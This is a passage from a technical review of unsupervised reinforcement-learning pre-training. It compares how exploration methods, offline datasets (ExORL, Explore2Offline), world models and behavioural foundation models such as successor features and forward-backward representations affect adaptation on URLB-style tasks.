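One way to keep fine-tuning from erasing a pre-trained policy is to freeze its weights. In Crafter, Du and colleagues trained a new agent from random weights and used the frozen policy only to help it explore. Like most Q-learning agents, the new one occasionally tried a random action, and they replaced half of these with actions from the pre-trained policy. This guided exploration was more reliable than fine-tuning. ELLM with goals as an input did best on average, though results varied widely between tasks and seeds.

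The new agent gives up the benefit that good initial weights could provide, but its critic has no wrong value estimates to unlearn. The agent can also ignore the guide once it has found something better. In Housekeep, RND and APT did comparatively better under guided exploration than under fine-tuning, which makes sense because their rewards were less related to tidying than ELLM's.

Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, had already argued that fine-tuning weights is not enough for efficient transfer in difficult domains. Their method, Behavior Transfer, uses pre-trained policies to explore the new task. It found better solutions than training without pre-training, and combining it with ordinary fine-tuning brought further gains. Gains were generally largest on tasks that needed structured exploration, including cases where the pre-trained behaviour didn't fit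 the task.

On the Jaco arm, by contrast, an ill-fitting actor did harm. A policy that explores in a consistent direction can be useful even if the direction is often wrong, provided the agent is free to follow it only some of the time. But an agent that starts with the same policy as its own actor has to unlearn this behavior before it can do anything else. URLB allows a pre-trained policy to be used only as the initial actor, so it may undervalue exploration policies that would make good guides.

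### Would a critic trained on the right reward help?

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (July 2026) found that even a critic pre-trained on task reward usually isn't valuable, which suggests that learning the wrong reward is not the only reason a URLB critic fails. They used six simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting a block and putting a can in a bin. For each task, they trained a policy to imitate between 10 and 100 expert demonstrations. They then fine-tuned it with a critic that had either learned from the same demonstrations, including their rewards, or started from random weights.

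The pre-trained critic gave little or no improvement and made learning worse on several tasks. Any early lead it gave disappeared with further training. The result also held for a second algorithm and with many more updates per step.

Dong and colleagues say this is because a critic's predictions are specific to one policy. The pre-trained critic estimates the return from following the imitation policy, but fine-tuning needs values for the better policy it is moving towards. The critics for these two policies ranked actions differently even when the imitation policy already succeeded almost every time. Three attempts to push the pre-trained critic towards better policies using only the stored data did not close the gap.

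Another problem was that a single imitation policy takes nearly the same action whenever it is in a given state, so its critic learns how good the state is but hardly anything about how actions compare. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the same demonstrations, ran them in the environment, and started the critic's training on the combined data. This improved fine-tuning performance by an average of 26 percent over the ordinary pre-trained critic, and five additional policies worked best among the numbers they tried.

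URLB's pre-trained critic was trained for both the wrong policy and the wrong reward, so these results are another reason to discard it. But the comparison favours random critics more than URLB does. In Dong and colleagues' main experiments, the demonstrations stay in the replay buffer with their task rewards and supply half of every training batch, so a random critic can learn the basics from them very quickly. In URLB, a random critic starts with an empty buffer and has to wait for the agent to earn its first rewards, so a pre-trained critic might still help there. The study also starts from successful demonstrations, which are very different from reward-free exploration, so it doesn't test whether an agent that has explored widely and kept its data could train a better critic than one that has only expert demonstrations.

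## Can exploration quality be separated from adaptation efficiency?

In URLB, the agent explores during pre-training, and its performance after fine-tuning is used to judge that exploration. Laskin and colleagues write that the quality of exploration depends on the intrinsic reward, and that adaptation efficiency on a downstream task measures the quality of pre-training. Ranking exploration methods this way assumes that if two intrinsic rewards lead to different scores after the same 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the one with the higher score produced better exploration.

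That would follow if the score depended only on where the agent had been. In fact it depends on three things:

$$\text{score}=A\big(W(\mathcal D)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the data the agent gathered, $W$ is the training that turns the data into weights, and $A$ is the fine-tuning method. URLB keeps $A$ nearly constant. All eight methods also pre-train with DDPG, but $W$ still varies because the intrinsic reward not only determines where the agent goes but is also what the critic learns to predict and the actor learns to maximise. Replacing ICM with RND therefore changes both the data and what the networks learn from it.

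### Two thought experiments

Suppose two walker agents collect the same 2 million transitions. One uses them to train an actor and critic on a novelty reward, and the other to train a world model. Although both explored identically, the second will probably score much higher after fine-tuning, because a world model transfers to a new task far better than a critic does. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the second agent had explored better.

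Suppose an agent explores very well. It learns to stand early in pre-training, then to walk, run and flip, until all of this is familiar. It spends its last 200,000 steps trying to balance on its head, because little else is still novel. Its data contains good examples of all four walker tasks, but URLB empties the replay buffer and fine-tunes the final policy, which is useless for every one of them. A much worse explorer that discovered only a clumsy shuffle, and was still shuffling when pre-training ended, could get a higher score.

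### ExORL: handing over the data

One remedy is to hand over the data and throw away the weights. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, did this with ExORL, which has three steps:

1. An exploration method controls a body for 1 million steps without reward and saves every transition. There are nine methods: URLB's eight, and one that takes uniformly random actions.
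2. For each task, the researchers compute the reward of every saved transition.
3. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled data for 500,000 updates. The researchers then run the policy for 10 episodes to measure its return.

In offline learning, the critic may overrate an action that never appears in the data, and the agent can't try the action to find out. Three of the five offline algorithms in the study guard against this. CRR copies only the stored actions that its critic rates well, CQL makes the critic pessimistic, and TD3+BC penalises actions that differ from the stored ones. The fourth, behaviour cloning, imitates the data. The fifth is plain TD3, a successor of DDPG that has two critics but no such safeguard.

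Plain TD3 usually outperformed methods that keep the agent close to the behaviour in the dataset. The paper suggests this is because exploratory data covers so many actions that the critic rarely has to extrapolate, and because the behaviour those methods stay close to was never meant to solve the task. Trained on a single walker dataset, TD3 came close to solving both standing and walking, but was further from optimal at running.

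The researchers also compared ProtoRL's data with the replay buffer of a TD3 agent that had trained only to stand. Averaged over the walker's stand, walk, run and flip tasks, ProtoRL's data gave 106 percent better performance, or about twice the return. The standing agent's buffer is a weak baseline for the other three tasks, since that agent was not rewarded for moving around. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks with a mixture that was one-quarter exploratory as with exploratory data alone.

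On the Jaco arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight intrinsic rewards. Yarats and colleagues attribute this to over-exploration, because the intrinsic rewards drove the arm to positions outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. ExORL discards the weights, so this failure came from the data. Rajeswar and colleagues also found that random actions were among the best ways to pre-train a world model on the arm, and their results therefore had at least partly the same cause.

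ExORL also helps explain why longer pre-training often hurt URLB's agents. ExORL collected walker datasets of 100,000 to 10 million transitions with all nine methods and trained TD3 on each. Performance generally rose with dataset size, whereas URLB's average walker score fell after 500,000 steps of pre-training. If the data becomes more useful while the fine-tuned agent gets worse, the decline must come from the pre-trained weights or from fine-tuning.

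A further experiment suggests that losing early data may be one cause. Training only on the later parts of ICM's data hurt performance, so the early transitions were still valuable. If URLB's buffer of 1 million transitions drops the oldest first, as is usual, an agent that explores for 2 million steps has none of its early data left to learn from by the end.

### Explore2Offline: more explorers, one learner

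Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed nearly the same test at the same time, called Explore2Offline. ExORL compares several offline learners, whereas Explore2Offline uses only CRR and concentrates on prediction-based exploration. It also includes a new explorer, Intrinsic Model Predictive Control (IMPC), which uses a learned dynamics model to plan toward novel states, and an agent that collects data while learning the task.

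The 14 tasks involve a ball and cup, a finger that turns an object, a two-dimensional reaching arm, and the walker. Half are harder variants, with less helpful starting positions or sparser rewards. Datasets contain up to 5 million transitions, and the researchers trained three policies on each. The table gives average returns with the largest datasets, calculated from the published results for each task.

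| Source of the data | All 14 tasks | The four walker tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows the task | 935 | 982 |
| IMPC with RND | 624 | 140 |
| RND | 561 | 224 |
| Next-step prediction error | 543 | 228 |
| Disagreement | 512 | 195 |
| IMPC with Disagreement | 508 | 409 |
| Random actions | 494 | 184 |
| ICM | 364 | 153 |

Random actions did almost as well as most intrinsic rewards, partly because some of the tasks need little exploration. On the original ball-and-cup task, random data led to a return of 943. In the harder variant, without starting positions that make the catch trivial, random data led to a return of 0, while every intrinsic reward led to at least 882. The choice of tasks therefore determines both how much a good explorer can gain and which explorer looks best. For example, IMPC with RND has the highest average among the agents without a task, but the lowest on the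 walker.

Lambert and colleagues report that a dataset's size predicted final performance considerably better than the rewards it contained. This is unsurprising, since their datasets ranged from 2,000 to 5 million transitions. The finding doesn't help in choosing between two equally large datasets.

### Do the two tests rank explorers alike?

URLB and ExORL both used the walker's walk and run tasks and the same eight intrinsic rewards. In ExORL, DIAYN's data gave the best offline results with small exploration budgets, and ICM's data gave the best with the largest budgets. The rankings differed in URLB, which fine-tuned the pre-trained agents. After 100,000 steps of pre-training, DIAYN had the lowest return of the eight on walking, 584, compared with 911 for Disagreement and 748 for training from scratch. After 2 million steps, ICM's return on walking was 713, compared with 828 for RND.

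Some results agree better. The experiments with GFA-RFE, the method derived from reward-free theory, used offline training on data from four of URLB's methods and covered the same eight walker and quadruped tasks.

| Method | Fine-tuned from weights, percent of expert | Trained offline on the data, return |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 75 | 668 |
| Disagreement | 74 | 689 |
| APT | 60 | 659 |
| DIAYN | 59 | 277 |

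RND and Disagreement lead in both columns, and DIAYN comes last in both. APT nearly matches the leaders offline, so its poor URLB score probably reflects what its weights retained more than which states it visited. DIAYN does about as well as APT after fine-tuning but far worse offline. It succeeded in ExORL, and the difference may be due to dataset size. An agent that learns 16 recognisable behaviours could reach useful states quickly and then find few new ones, though nobody has tested this explanation.

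ICM's results show that offline scores don't measure exploration alone either. In ExORL, TD3 nearly solved standing and walking with exploratory data, and ICM's data was about as useful as that of ProtoRL or APS. Lambert and colleagues' ICM agent collected five times as many transitions, yet CRR reached returns of only 242 and 60 on the same two tasks. The offline learner is one likely reason, since TD3 beat CRR on ICM's data at every dataset size in ExORL. But the two ICM agents also explored with different reinforcement learning algorithms, so their data probably differed too.

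An offline test therefore replaces $A(W(\mathcal D))$ with a different joint measure, in which the offline algorithm replaces both $W$ and $A$. *Expert or not?* (2025), a study of how to assess offline datasets, accordingly notes that judging a dataset by results means training a range of algorithms on it. The separation works best when the data is very good. On CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, *NFQ2.0* (2025) found that learning and exploration could be largely separated, provided the data included good trajectories that reached the goal. Even then, it was hard to tell which of the resulting policies was best, or when to stop training, without trying the policies in the environment.

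### Measuring coverage directly

Exploration can also be measured without training a learner, by counting the states that an agent visits. The count can describe either the pre-training data, which is relevant to someone who will train on it, or the final policy, which is relevant to someone who will start from it. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* reports both for ROVER in a row of rooms and a maze, as the number of steps needed to visit every state. The final policy, starting again, needed only about a tenth as many steps as ROVER did during pre-training.

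A method designed to maximise coverage can still produce final policies that cover little of the environment. In the U-shaped ball maze, random actions covered 76 percent of the cells. The final policies of MaxEnt, an older method that maximises the entropy of visited states, covered 17 percent when learning from images and 20 percent when learning from position and velocity, less than any other method in the comparison.

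Coverage also depends on what counts as a different state. In the maze experiment, coverage is measured without velocity, so a ball rolling through a cell and a ball at rest there count as the same state. This is sensible if later tasks are about reaching places. For the walker, a measure without velocity would not reflect learning to run.

Wider coverage is not always better. SEMDICE's policies had the highest state entropy on URLB's bodies and also adapted quickly, which suggests that coverage helps. But on the Jaco arm in ExORL, the methods that explored more widely collected data that was less useful than data from random actions. Coverage is probably a good measure of exploration quality while an agent is still missing states that matter, but not when the additional states lie outside the region where tasks take place.

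### Surprise on an expert's trajectories

Rajeswar and colleagues tried a measure that takes the tasks into account. They recorded an expert's trajectories on each URLB task and computed the intrinsic reward that an exploring agent would assign to them. They then measured how this reward correlated across tasks with the agent's score after fine-tuning.

| Intrinsic reward | Correlation with final score | p-value |
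|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian Surprise (LBS) | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| ICM | −0.54 | 0.07 |
| Plan2Explore | −0.34 | 0.28 |
| RND | −0.03 | 0.91 |

A negative correlation means that the expert's behaviour earns more intrinsic reward on the tasks where the agent ends up doing worse. This makes sense for LBS, where a high reward for running means that the agent's world model hasn't learned to predict running, so planning with it will go badly. The high reward would also still lead the agent to explore that behaviour. With RND, the intrinsic reward for an expert's running barely predicts how well the agent will learn to run.

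LBS also had the best overall score, and Rajeswar and colleagues think the correlation may be one reason. The evidence is weak. With only twelve tasks, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is −0.87 to −0.04 for LBS and −0.59 to 0.55 for RND. These intervals overlap too much to establish a difference between the two methods. The researchers also ran four tests. If no real correlations existed, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19 percent of the time.

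The twelve tasks are not independent either, because they come in groups of four that share a body. If the arm had low scores and high surprise for unrelated reasons, that alone could produce much of the correlation. Repeating the analysis within each body would remove this problem but leave only four points per correlation.

A second measure in the same study, Latent Dynamics Discrepancy, is the average difference between the world model's predictions along an expert's trajectories before and after fine-tuning. The more the predictions changed, the worse the original model was for planning relative to the fine-tuned one, with a correlation of −0.62 (p = 0.03). This comes closer to measuring exploration, since it shows whether the model had already learned during pre-training what happens in the parts of the environment the task involves. The sample is just as small, though. Both measures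 also require an expert, so they can help analyse a benchmark but can't guide an agent that faces unknown tasks.

### Crossing every explorer with every adaptation method

Statisticians separate two influences with a factorial design, which tests every combination of them. If $Y_{ij}$ is the score of exploration method $i$ with adaptation method $j$, then

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+e_i+a_j+(ea)_{ij}+\text{noise}.$$

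The term $\mu$ is the overall average, $e_i$ is the contribution of the exploration method, $a_j$ is that of the adaptation method, and $(ea)_{ij}$ is their interaction. If the interaction is zero, the difference between two explorers is the same whichever adaptation method follows, so a single number can describe exploration quality. If the interaction is large, the best explorer can depend on the adaptation method. URLB tests only one adaptation method, which is one column of the design, so its results can't be used to estimate the interaction.

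EUCLID's results on the quadruped's walk task, set beside URLB's, provide a small example.

| Intrinsic reward | URLB's DDPG | EUCLID with one head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 721 | 874 | 153 |
| APT | 434 | 864 | 430 |
| DIAYN | 406 | 859 | 453 |

Without an interaction, the three differences would be about equal. Part of the discrepancy is a ceiling effect, since all the EUCLID scores are already close to the expert's and a better explorer could hardly raise them. The comparison also isn't a clean factorial experiment, because each agent collected its own data.

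A clean experiment would save one dataset for each exploration method and use it with every storage and adaptation method. The storage methods could include an actor and critic, a world model, and the raw data. Because DDPG can learn from another agent's transitions, researchers could also train RND's actor and critic on ICM's data, and vice versa. This would separate the two roles of the intrinsic reward. Nine exploration methods, four storage methods and three adaptation methods make 108 combinations. With twelve tasks and ten seeds, that is 12,960 runs, less than twice the 7,680 in URLB.

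ExORL comes closest to separating the two on the data side, by training five offline learners on the same data from each of nine explorers. TD3's advantage was fairly consistent, while the ranking of explorers changed from body to body. But ExORL has no fine-tuning and no pre-trained weights, so it leaves out the part of the design that URLB measures. Rajeswar and colleagues' transfer experiments cover some of that part by crossing several intrinsic rewards with different sets of retained networks, with and without a planner. But each agent explored with the help of its own world model, so the data was not independent of the model that stored it.

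### 24 intrinsic rewards and three world models

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026), the largest study of this kind, combined 24 intrinsic rewards with three versions of the Dreamer agent. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations, NE-Dreamer by predicting the encoding of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer by matching its internal state to the encoding of the current one.

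Two features of the design address the thought experiments. The intrinsic reward never trains the world model directly, so it can affect the model only through the data the agent collects. Before adaptation, the researchers also discard the actor, critic and reward predictor, then train new ones inside the pre-trained model before the agent begins to practise. An agent that explores well but finishes pre-training with a useless policy is therefore not penalised for that policy. The agent does keep its replay buffer, so the test measures the world model and the stored data together.

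Keller and colleagues tested adaptation on the walker, which had 200,000 steps to learn to run, and on Craftax, a fast version of the Crafter game, with 500,000 steps. The best combination in Craftax was DreamerV3 with Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies RND's long-term novelty by a measure of novelty within the current episode. This combination scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well.

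The results show clear signs that the exploration reward and the world model interact. In Craftax, before any practice on the task, prediction-based and entropy-based rewards did best with DreamerV3, while skill-based rewards did better with the other two world models. The ranking also depended on the measure of adaptation. When the walker learned from joint readings, RND with R2-Dreamer had the highest return at the end of practice, but ICM with R2-Dreamer saved the most practice in reaching a given return.

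Keller and colleagues conclude that prediction-based curiosity with DreamerV3 is the strongest combination overall. Their summary favours large families because it represents each family by its four best methods. Curiosity has nine methods and entropy only four, so all the entropy methods count, including the failures. ProtoRL, an entropy method, had an average adaptation gain over training from scratch of 25.8 percentage points, compared with 23.8 for NGU and 20.1 for RND. On this scale, 100 is the score of an agent trained on the task. The averages cover nine settings, which combine walker joint readings, walker images and Craftax with each of the three world models.

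The study doesn't fully separate exploration from storage either. The exploring policy trains inside the world model and computes novelty from the model's internal state, so changing the world model also changes where the agent goes. If skill-based rewards do better with NE-Dreamer, the reason could be better data or better use of similar data. Training all three world models on the same saved transitions would distinguish these explanations.

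One of the study's smaller experiments does hold the data and the world model fixed, and agents that had explored equally well still scored differently after fine-tuning. With seven of the best intrinsic rewards, the researchers varied only how long the new actor and critic trained inside the frozen model before fine-tuning. For the walker with image observations, going from 5,000 to 50,000 and then 500,000 updates improved both the initial policy and the score after fine-tuning. In Craftax, 50,000 updates gave a better initial policy than 5,000 but a lower score after fine-tuning, and 500,000 lowered that score further. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy became committed to the parts of the game that the model had already learned.

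## Adapting with few or no fine-tuning steps

Keller and colleagues' agents trained a new actor and critic before practising a task. An agent can prepare even earlier by learning policies for a huge range of possible rewards during pre-training. Once it is given the task's reward, it only has to find the matching policy.

### Successor features

Suppose each task's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state:

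$$r(s)=\phi(s)^\top w=\phi_1(s)\,w_1+\dots+\phi_d(s)\,w_d$$

The features $\phi(s)$ are the same for every task, and $w$ holds the weights of one task. A policy's successor features are the discounted sum of the features it will pass through after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

The weights don't change from step to step, so they factor out of the return, which gives $Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$. An agent that knows a policy's successor features can compute that policy's return on any task of this kind with one dot product.

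For example, the walker's features could be its forward speed and torso height, each between 0 and 1. Standing still keeps the two features at (0, 1), and running keeps them at (0.9, 0.5). With a discount of 0.9, the discounted sum of a constant feature is ten times its value, so the successor features are (0, 10) for standing and (9, 5) for running. Suppose a new task comes with three states labelled with rewards. An upright walker earns 0.8 when still and 1.0 at full speed, and a crouched walker with a height of 0.5 earns 0.6 at full speed. A weight of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on height fits all three rewards. Standing is then worth 8 and running 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, so the agent should stand. With the weights swapped, running would be worth 8.2 and standing 2.

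Real methods learn a policy $\pi_w$ for every weight vector instead of two fixed behaviours. Each update draws a random $w$, treats $\phi(s)^\top w$ as the reward, and trains an actor and a critic that take $w$ as an extra input. The critic predicts the whole vector $\psi$, not a single return. When the task arrives, linear regression on states with known rewards gives its weights:

$$w_r=\arg\min_w\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[(r(s)-\phi(s)^\top w)^2\big]$$

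Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data. The agent then runs $\pi_{w_r}$. VISR and APS infer their tasks this way.

The regression can fail badly if the reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the task rewards only half speed, so that an upright walker earns 1 at a speed of 0.5 and 0 at speeds of 0 and 1. The best linear fit puts a weight of 0 on speed and 1/3 on height, so the agent stands still and earns no reward.

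### Forward-backward representations

Somebody, or some training objective, has to supply the features. Forward-backward (FB) representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, derive them from the environment's dynamics. They start from the successor measure $M^\pi(s'\mid s,a)$, the expected discounted number of future visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up gives the return for any reward at all. But a full table of $M$ would need an entry for every pair of a starting point and a future state. FB therefore trains two networks whose outputs are short vectors, and approximates the table by their product:

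$$M^{\pi_w}(s'\mid s,a)\approx F(s,a,w)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The forward network $F$ summarises where the policy goes from here, and the backward network $B$ describes the state it might reach. Substituting this into the return gives

$$Q_r(s,a)\approx F(s,a,w)^\top\sum_{s'}\rho(s')B(s')r(s')=F(s,a,w)^\top w_r,\qquad w_r=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\rho}\big[B(s')\,r(s')\big].$$

The agent computes the task vector $w_r$ by averaging $B$ over its data, weighting each state by its reward. In each state $s$, it then chooses the action $a$ that maximises $F(s,a,w_r)^\top w_r$.

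Other methods keep features and successor features separate. HILP, for instance, learns features in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps needed to get from one to the other.

Researchers call all these agents behavioural foundation models (BFMs). *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) defines a BFM as an agent that trains on reward-free transitions from a given environment and can then produce approximately optimal policies for a large class of rewards without additional learning or planning. A standard BFM works with only one body in one environment, although the name suggests something as broad as a language model.

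Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested BFMs in environments whose layout or physics varied. In a grid with rearrangeable cells, BFMs adapted to new rewards as long as the arrangement stayed fixed, but their performance collapsed when they trained on several arrangements. The problem was less severe in a simulated humanoid that copied recorded motions. Training under varied wind and gravity raised its joint-position error from 117 to 133, because the policy averaged its actions over conditions it couldn't distinguish. Adding a network that estimates the current physics from recent experience reduced the error to 122.

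### What URLB does not provide

A zero-shot agent needs no fine-tuning, but it still needs to know the rewards of many states. The zero-shot policies tested in *The Laplacian Keyboard* use 10,000 labelled samples. A URLB agent starts fine-tuning with an empty replay buffer and gets rewards only for the transitions it experiences. It could collect 10,000 rewards in ten walker episodes, a tenth of its budget, but these would cover only the states its current behaviour reaches. If the Jaco arm never touched its target in that time, every reward would be zero, and so would the weight vector.

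Some rewards can't be computed for stored states even in principle. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, give direct human feedback and electricity prices as examples. Their remedy uses the BFM itself to look for rewards. At each step, the agent picks the weight vector

$$w_t=\arg\max_w\;\psi(s_t,w)^\top\hat w_t+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{\psi(s_t,w)^\top V_t^{-1}\,\psi(s_t,w)},$$

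where $\hat w_t$ is the current estimate of the task's weights and $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_k\phi(s_k)\phi(s_k)^\top$ records which features the agent has already seen. The first term is the predicted return. The second is large for policies that would visit features with few observed rewards, and $\beta_t$ sets how much that counts. If each feature marks one region of a grid, $V_t$ is just a list of visit counts plus a constant. Bagot and colleagues have tried this only in a 9 × 9 grid world. OptiBFM, an earlier method for inferring the task online, did about as well in Grigsby and colleagues' fixed grid as inference from a labelled dataset, though it needed most of the six episodes it had.

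BFMs also usually train on a dataset that another agent collected, very often an ExORL dataset. According to Grigsby and colleagues, when a BFM has to collect its own data, its actor tends to collapse onto narrow behaviour.

### Can one representation serve every reward?

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, answer that an exact representation exists only if its vectors have enough dimensions. With a finite number of states and actions, the vectors need at least one dimension per state-action pair, so 100 states and 4 actions would require 400. A walker's states and actions are continuous, so its vectors would need infinitely many. In practice, researchers use 50 or 100. Zheng and colleagues prove that with too few dimensions, the error in the predicted return is arbitrarily large for some rewards, though these may not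 include the rewards people care about.

Their second objection is that the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply to FB's training. FB's policy uses $F$ to choose actions, while $F$ has to predict where that policy goes, so each change to one shifts the target of the other. For an ordinary critic that evaluates a fixed policy, every exact update shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, which guarantees convergence. FB's update isn't guaranteed to shrink the error this way, though Zheng and colleagues note that FB might still converge. In an environment with just three states, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 updates.

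Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts the future visits of the policy that collected the data. That policy is fixed, so $F$ no longer depends on $w$, and in the three-state environment all the errors fell below about $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 updates. However, the agent improves on the old policy only once. It picks the best action now, assuming the old behaviour resumes afterwards. For example, if the data came from a walker that mostly stumbles, the agent values each action by the reward it would earn if it went back to stumbling afterwards.

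The table shows zero-shot returns on ExORL data, averaged over four tasks per body. ICVF is another method for learning features.

| Body | FB | One-step FB | ICVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |

One-step FB did better than FB in eight of ten domains, which included mazes and manipulation tasks. The paper's abstract gives the average improvement across all ten as 24 percent, while its results section gives One-step FB's average performance as 1.4 times FB's.

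FB's scores differ widely between papers, so comparisons with it call for caution. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because earlier papers disagreed, and their FB averages 246 on the quadruped and 271 on the cheetah. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, FB averages 612 on the quadruped and 622 on the cheetah with ExORL data that an APS agent collected. One-step FB barely beats the higher quadruped score and falls far short of the higher cheetah score. The set-ups are not identical, but the choice of FB implementation and data could matter more than the change from FB to one-step FB.

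Inference can fail even when the features are adequate. Suppose one state in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of only 0.001 but misses the entire task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) proposes an offline correction to the task vector to address this kind of problem, where high rewards are reconstructed inaccurately. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* corrects the zero-shot policy, also offline, by estimating how the states each policy visits differ from those in the dataset.

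### Rewards outside the linear span

*The Laplacian Keyboard* calculates how much an agent can lose when the reward is not a weighted sum of its features. Its features are the smoothest patterns over the states, where smooth means that the value changes little between states one step apart. Mathematically, they are the first $k$ eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the transition probabilities. If $v^*$ is the best possible return for the true reward and $v_k^*$ is the best possible return for its approximation, then

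$$\lVert v^*-v_k^*\rVert_\infty\le\frac{\lVert r\rVert_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}}}.$$

Here $\lVert r\rVert_G$ measures how much the reward changes between neighbouring states, and $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the smallest eigenvalue left out. With a discount of 0.99, $\lVert r\rVert_G = 0.05$ and $\lambda_{k+1} = 0.25$, the two returns differ by at most 10, compared with a return of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step. A reward confined to one small region varies much more sharply and needs many more features.

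Adding features should tighten the bound, but it does not always help in practice. The quadruped's zero-shot performance was best with a single feature, which captures torso height. Further features were hard to learn and added little.

The paper addresses this by switching between policies during an episode. A second policy, the meta-policy, selects a weight vector $w$ based on the current state. The corresponding $\pi_w$ then runs for five steps before the meta-policy selects again. In the half-speed example, no single weight vector worked, but alternating between running and standing could keep the speed near one half.

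The meta-policy has to learn from reward, and the researchers trained it for 200,000 steps, twice URLB's budget. With 50 features and the APS data, it improved on the zero-shot return by an average of 72 percent on the walker and 26 percent on the quadruped. On the cheetah, the average return did not improve, and the return for walking backward fell by 20 percent. Over the same 200,000 steps, the agent collected about twice as much return as TD3 trained from scratch on the walker, 3.5 times as much on the quadruped and 1.3 times as much on the cheetah, although TD3 did better on the cheetah's two backward tasks.

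The meta-policy could in principle match zero-shot performance by always outputting the zero-shot weights. But it isn't initialized with them and doesn't reliably learn them within 200,000 steps. Initializing it with the weights from the regression would be an obvious improvement when labelled data is available.

### Results from camera images

*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that FB and HILP do much worse when they learn from images. It traces this to the encoder, which learns together with the successor features and often attends to parts of the image unrelated to the body's motion. On the walker's stand task, HILP's reward estimates still ranked trajectories well but its return estimates did not, so the errors came mostly from predicting the future rather than from recognising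 a good posture.

SRCP trains the encoder separately. The encoder must support predictions of the next state and the action taken, both from the full image and from a version that keeps only the pixels that most influence the predicted return. SRCP also replaces the usual actor with a consistency policy, which is similar to a diffusion policy but faster, so that the agent can take different actions from the same posture.

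The table shows zero-shot returns with image inputs, averaged over four tasks per body, four ExORL datasets and four seeds. FDM is a simpler method that learns its features by predicting the next state.

| Body | FB | HILP | FDM | SRCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 115 | 238 | 401 | 453 |
| Quadruped | 183 | 232 | 231 | 355 |
| Cheetah | 184 | 454 | 303 | 543 |
| Jaco arm | 40 | 32 | 32 | 41 |

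SRCP's walker reaches about 50 percent of the URLB experts' score without fine-tuning. In URLB, Disagreement reached 40 percent after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning from images. But SRCP used prepared datasets and labelled rewards, and its score is still far below the 102 percent that Rajeswar and colleagues' pre-trained Dreamer agent averages on the walker after fine-tuning.

### Searching for a better policy in tens of episodes

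Regression picks one policy from a very large family, and it may not pick the best one. Sikchi and colleagues asked whether an agent could find a better policy in the family with a little practice. They froze the actor and searched only over the weight vector it takes as input. In the Control Suite models, this vector has 50 or 100 numbers, while an actor has millions of parameters.

Their first algorithm, ReLA, splits the return into two parts:

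$$Q_r^{\pi_w}(s,a)=\psi(s,a,w)^\top w_r+Q^{\text{residual}}(s,a)$$

ReLA estimates the return in two parts. The pre-trained successor features give the return from the part of the reward that the regression captured, and a small new critic learns the return from the rest. ReLA then changes $w$ in the direction that increases the sum.

The second algorithm, LoLA, does without a new critic:

1. It starts from the regression's answer, $\mu=w_r$, and draws several weight vectors close to $\mu$.
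2. It runs the policy for each vector from the same starting state, for 50 to 250 steps.
3. It adds up the rewards and uses the pre-trained successor features to estimate the return after the last step.
4. It moves $\mu$ towards vectors that did better than the average of the others.

Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on four kinds of BFM and 64 tasks, 45 of them with a humanoid. Returns rose by 10 to 40 percent over the zero-shot policy within a few tens of episodes. In 20 episodes, LoLA gained about 10 percent on the Control Suite (20,000 steps) and 40 percent on the humanoid (at most 6,000 steps).

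Only LoLA improved steadily on every body. ReLA's performance dropped at first in some environments, especially when steering a point through a maze, because its critic had to learn from a small amount of new data. LoLA avoids this drop partly because it has no critic to train, but it has to return the simulator to the same states repeatedly, including states from the middle of an episode. A physical robot can't do that, and URLB's procedure doesn't include it.

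Ordinary fine-tuning of all the actor's weights did much worse at the start. Within a few steps, humanoid agents trained this way lost what they had learned, and they did not recover quickly. This resembles the forgetting that Du and colleagues saw in Crafter.

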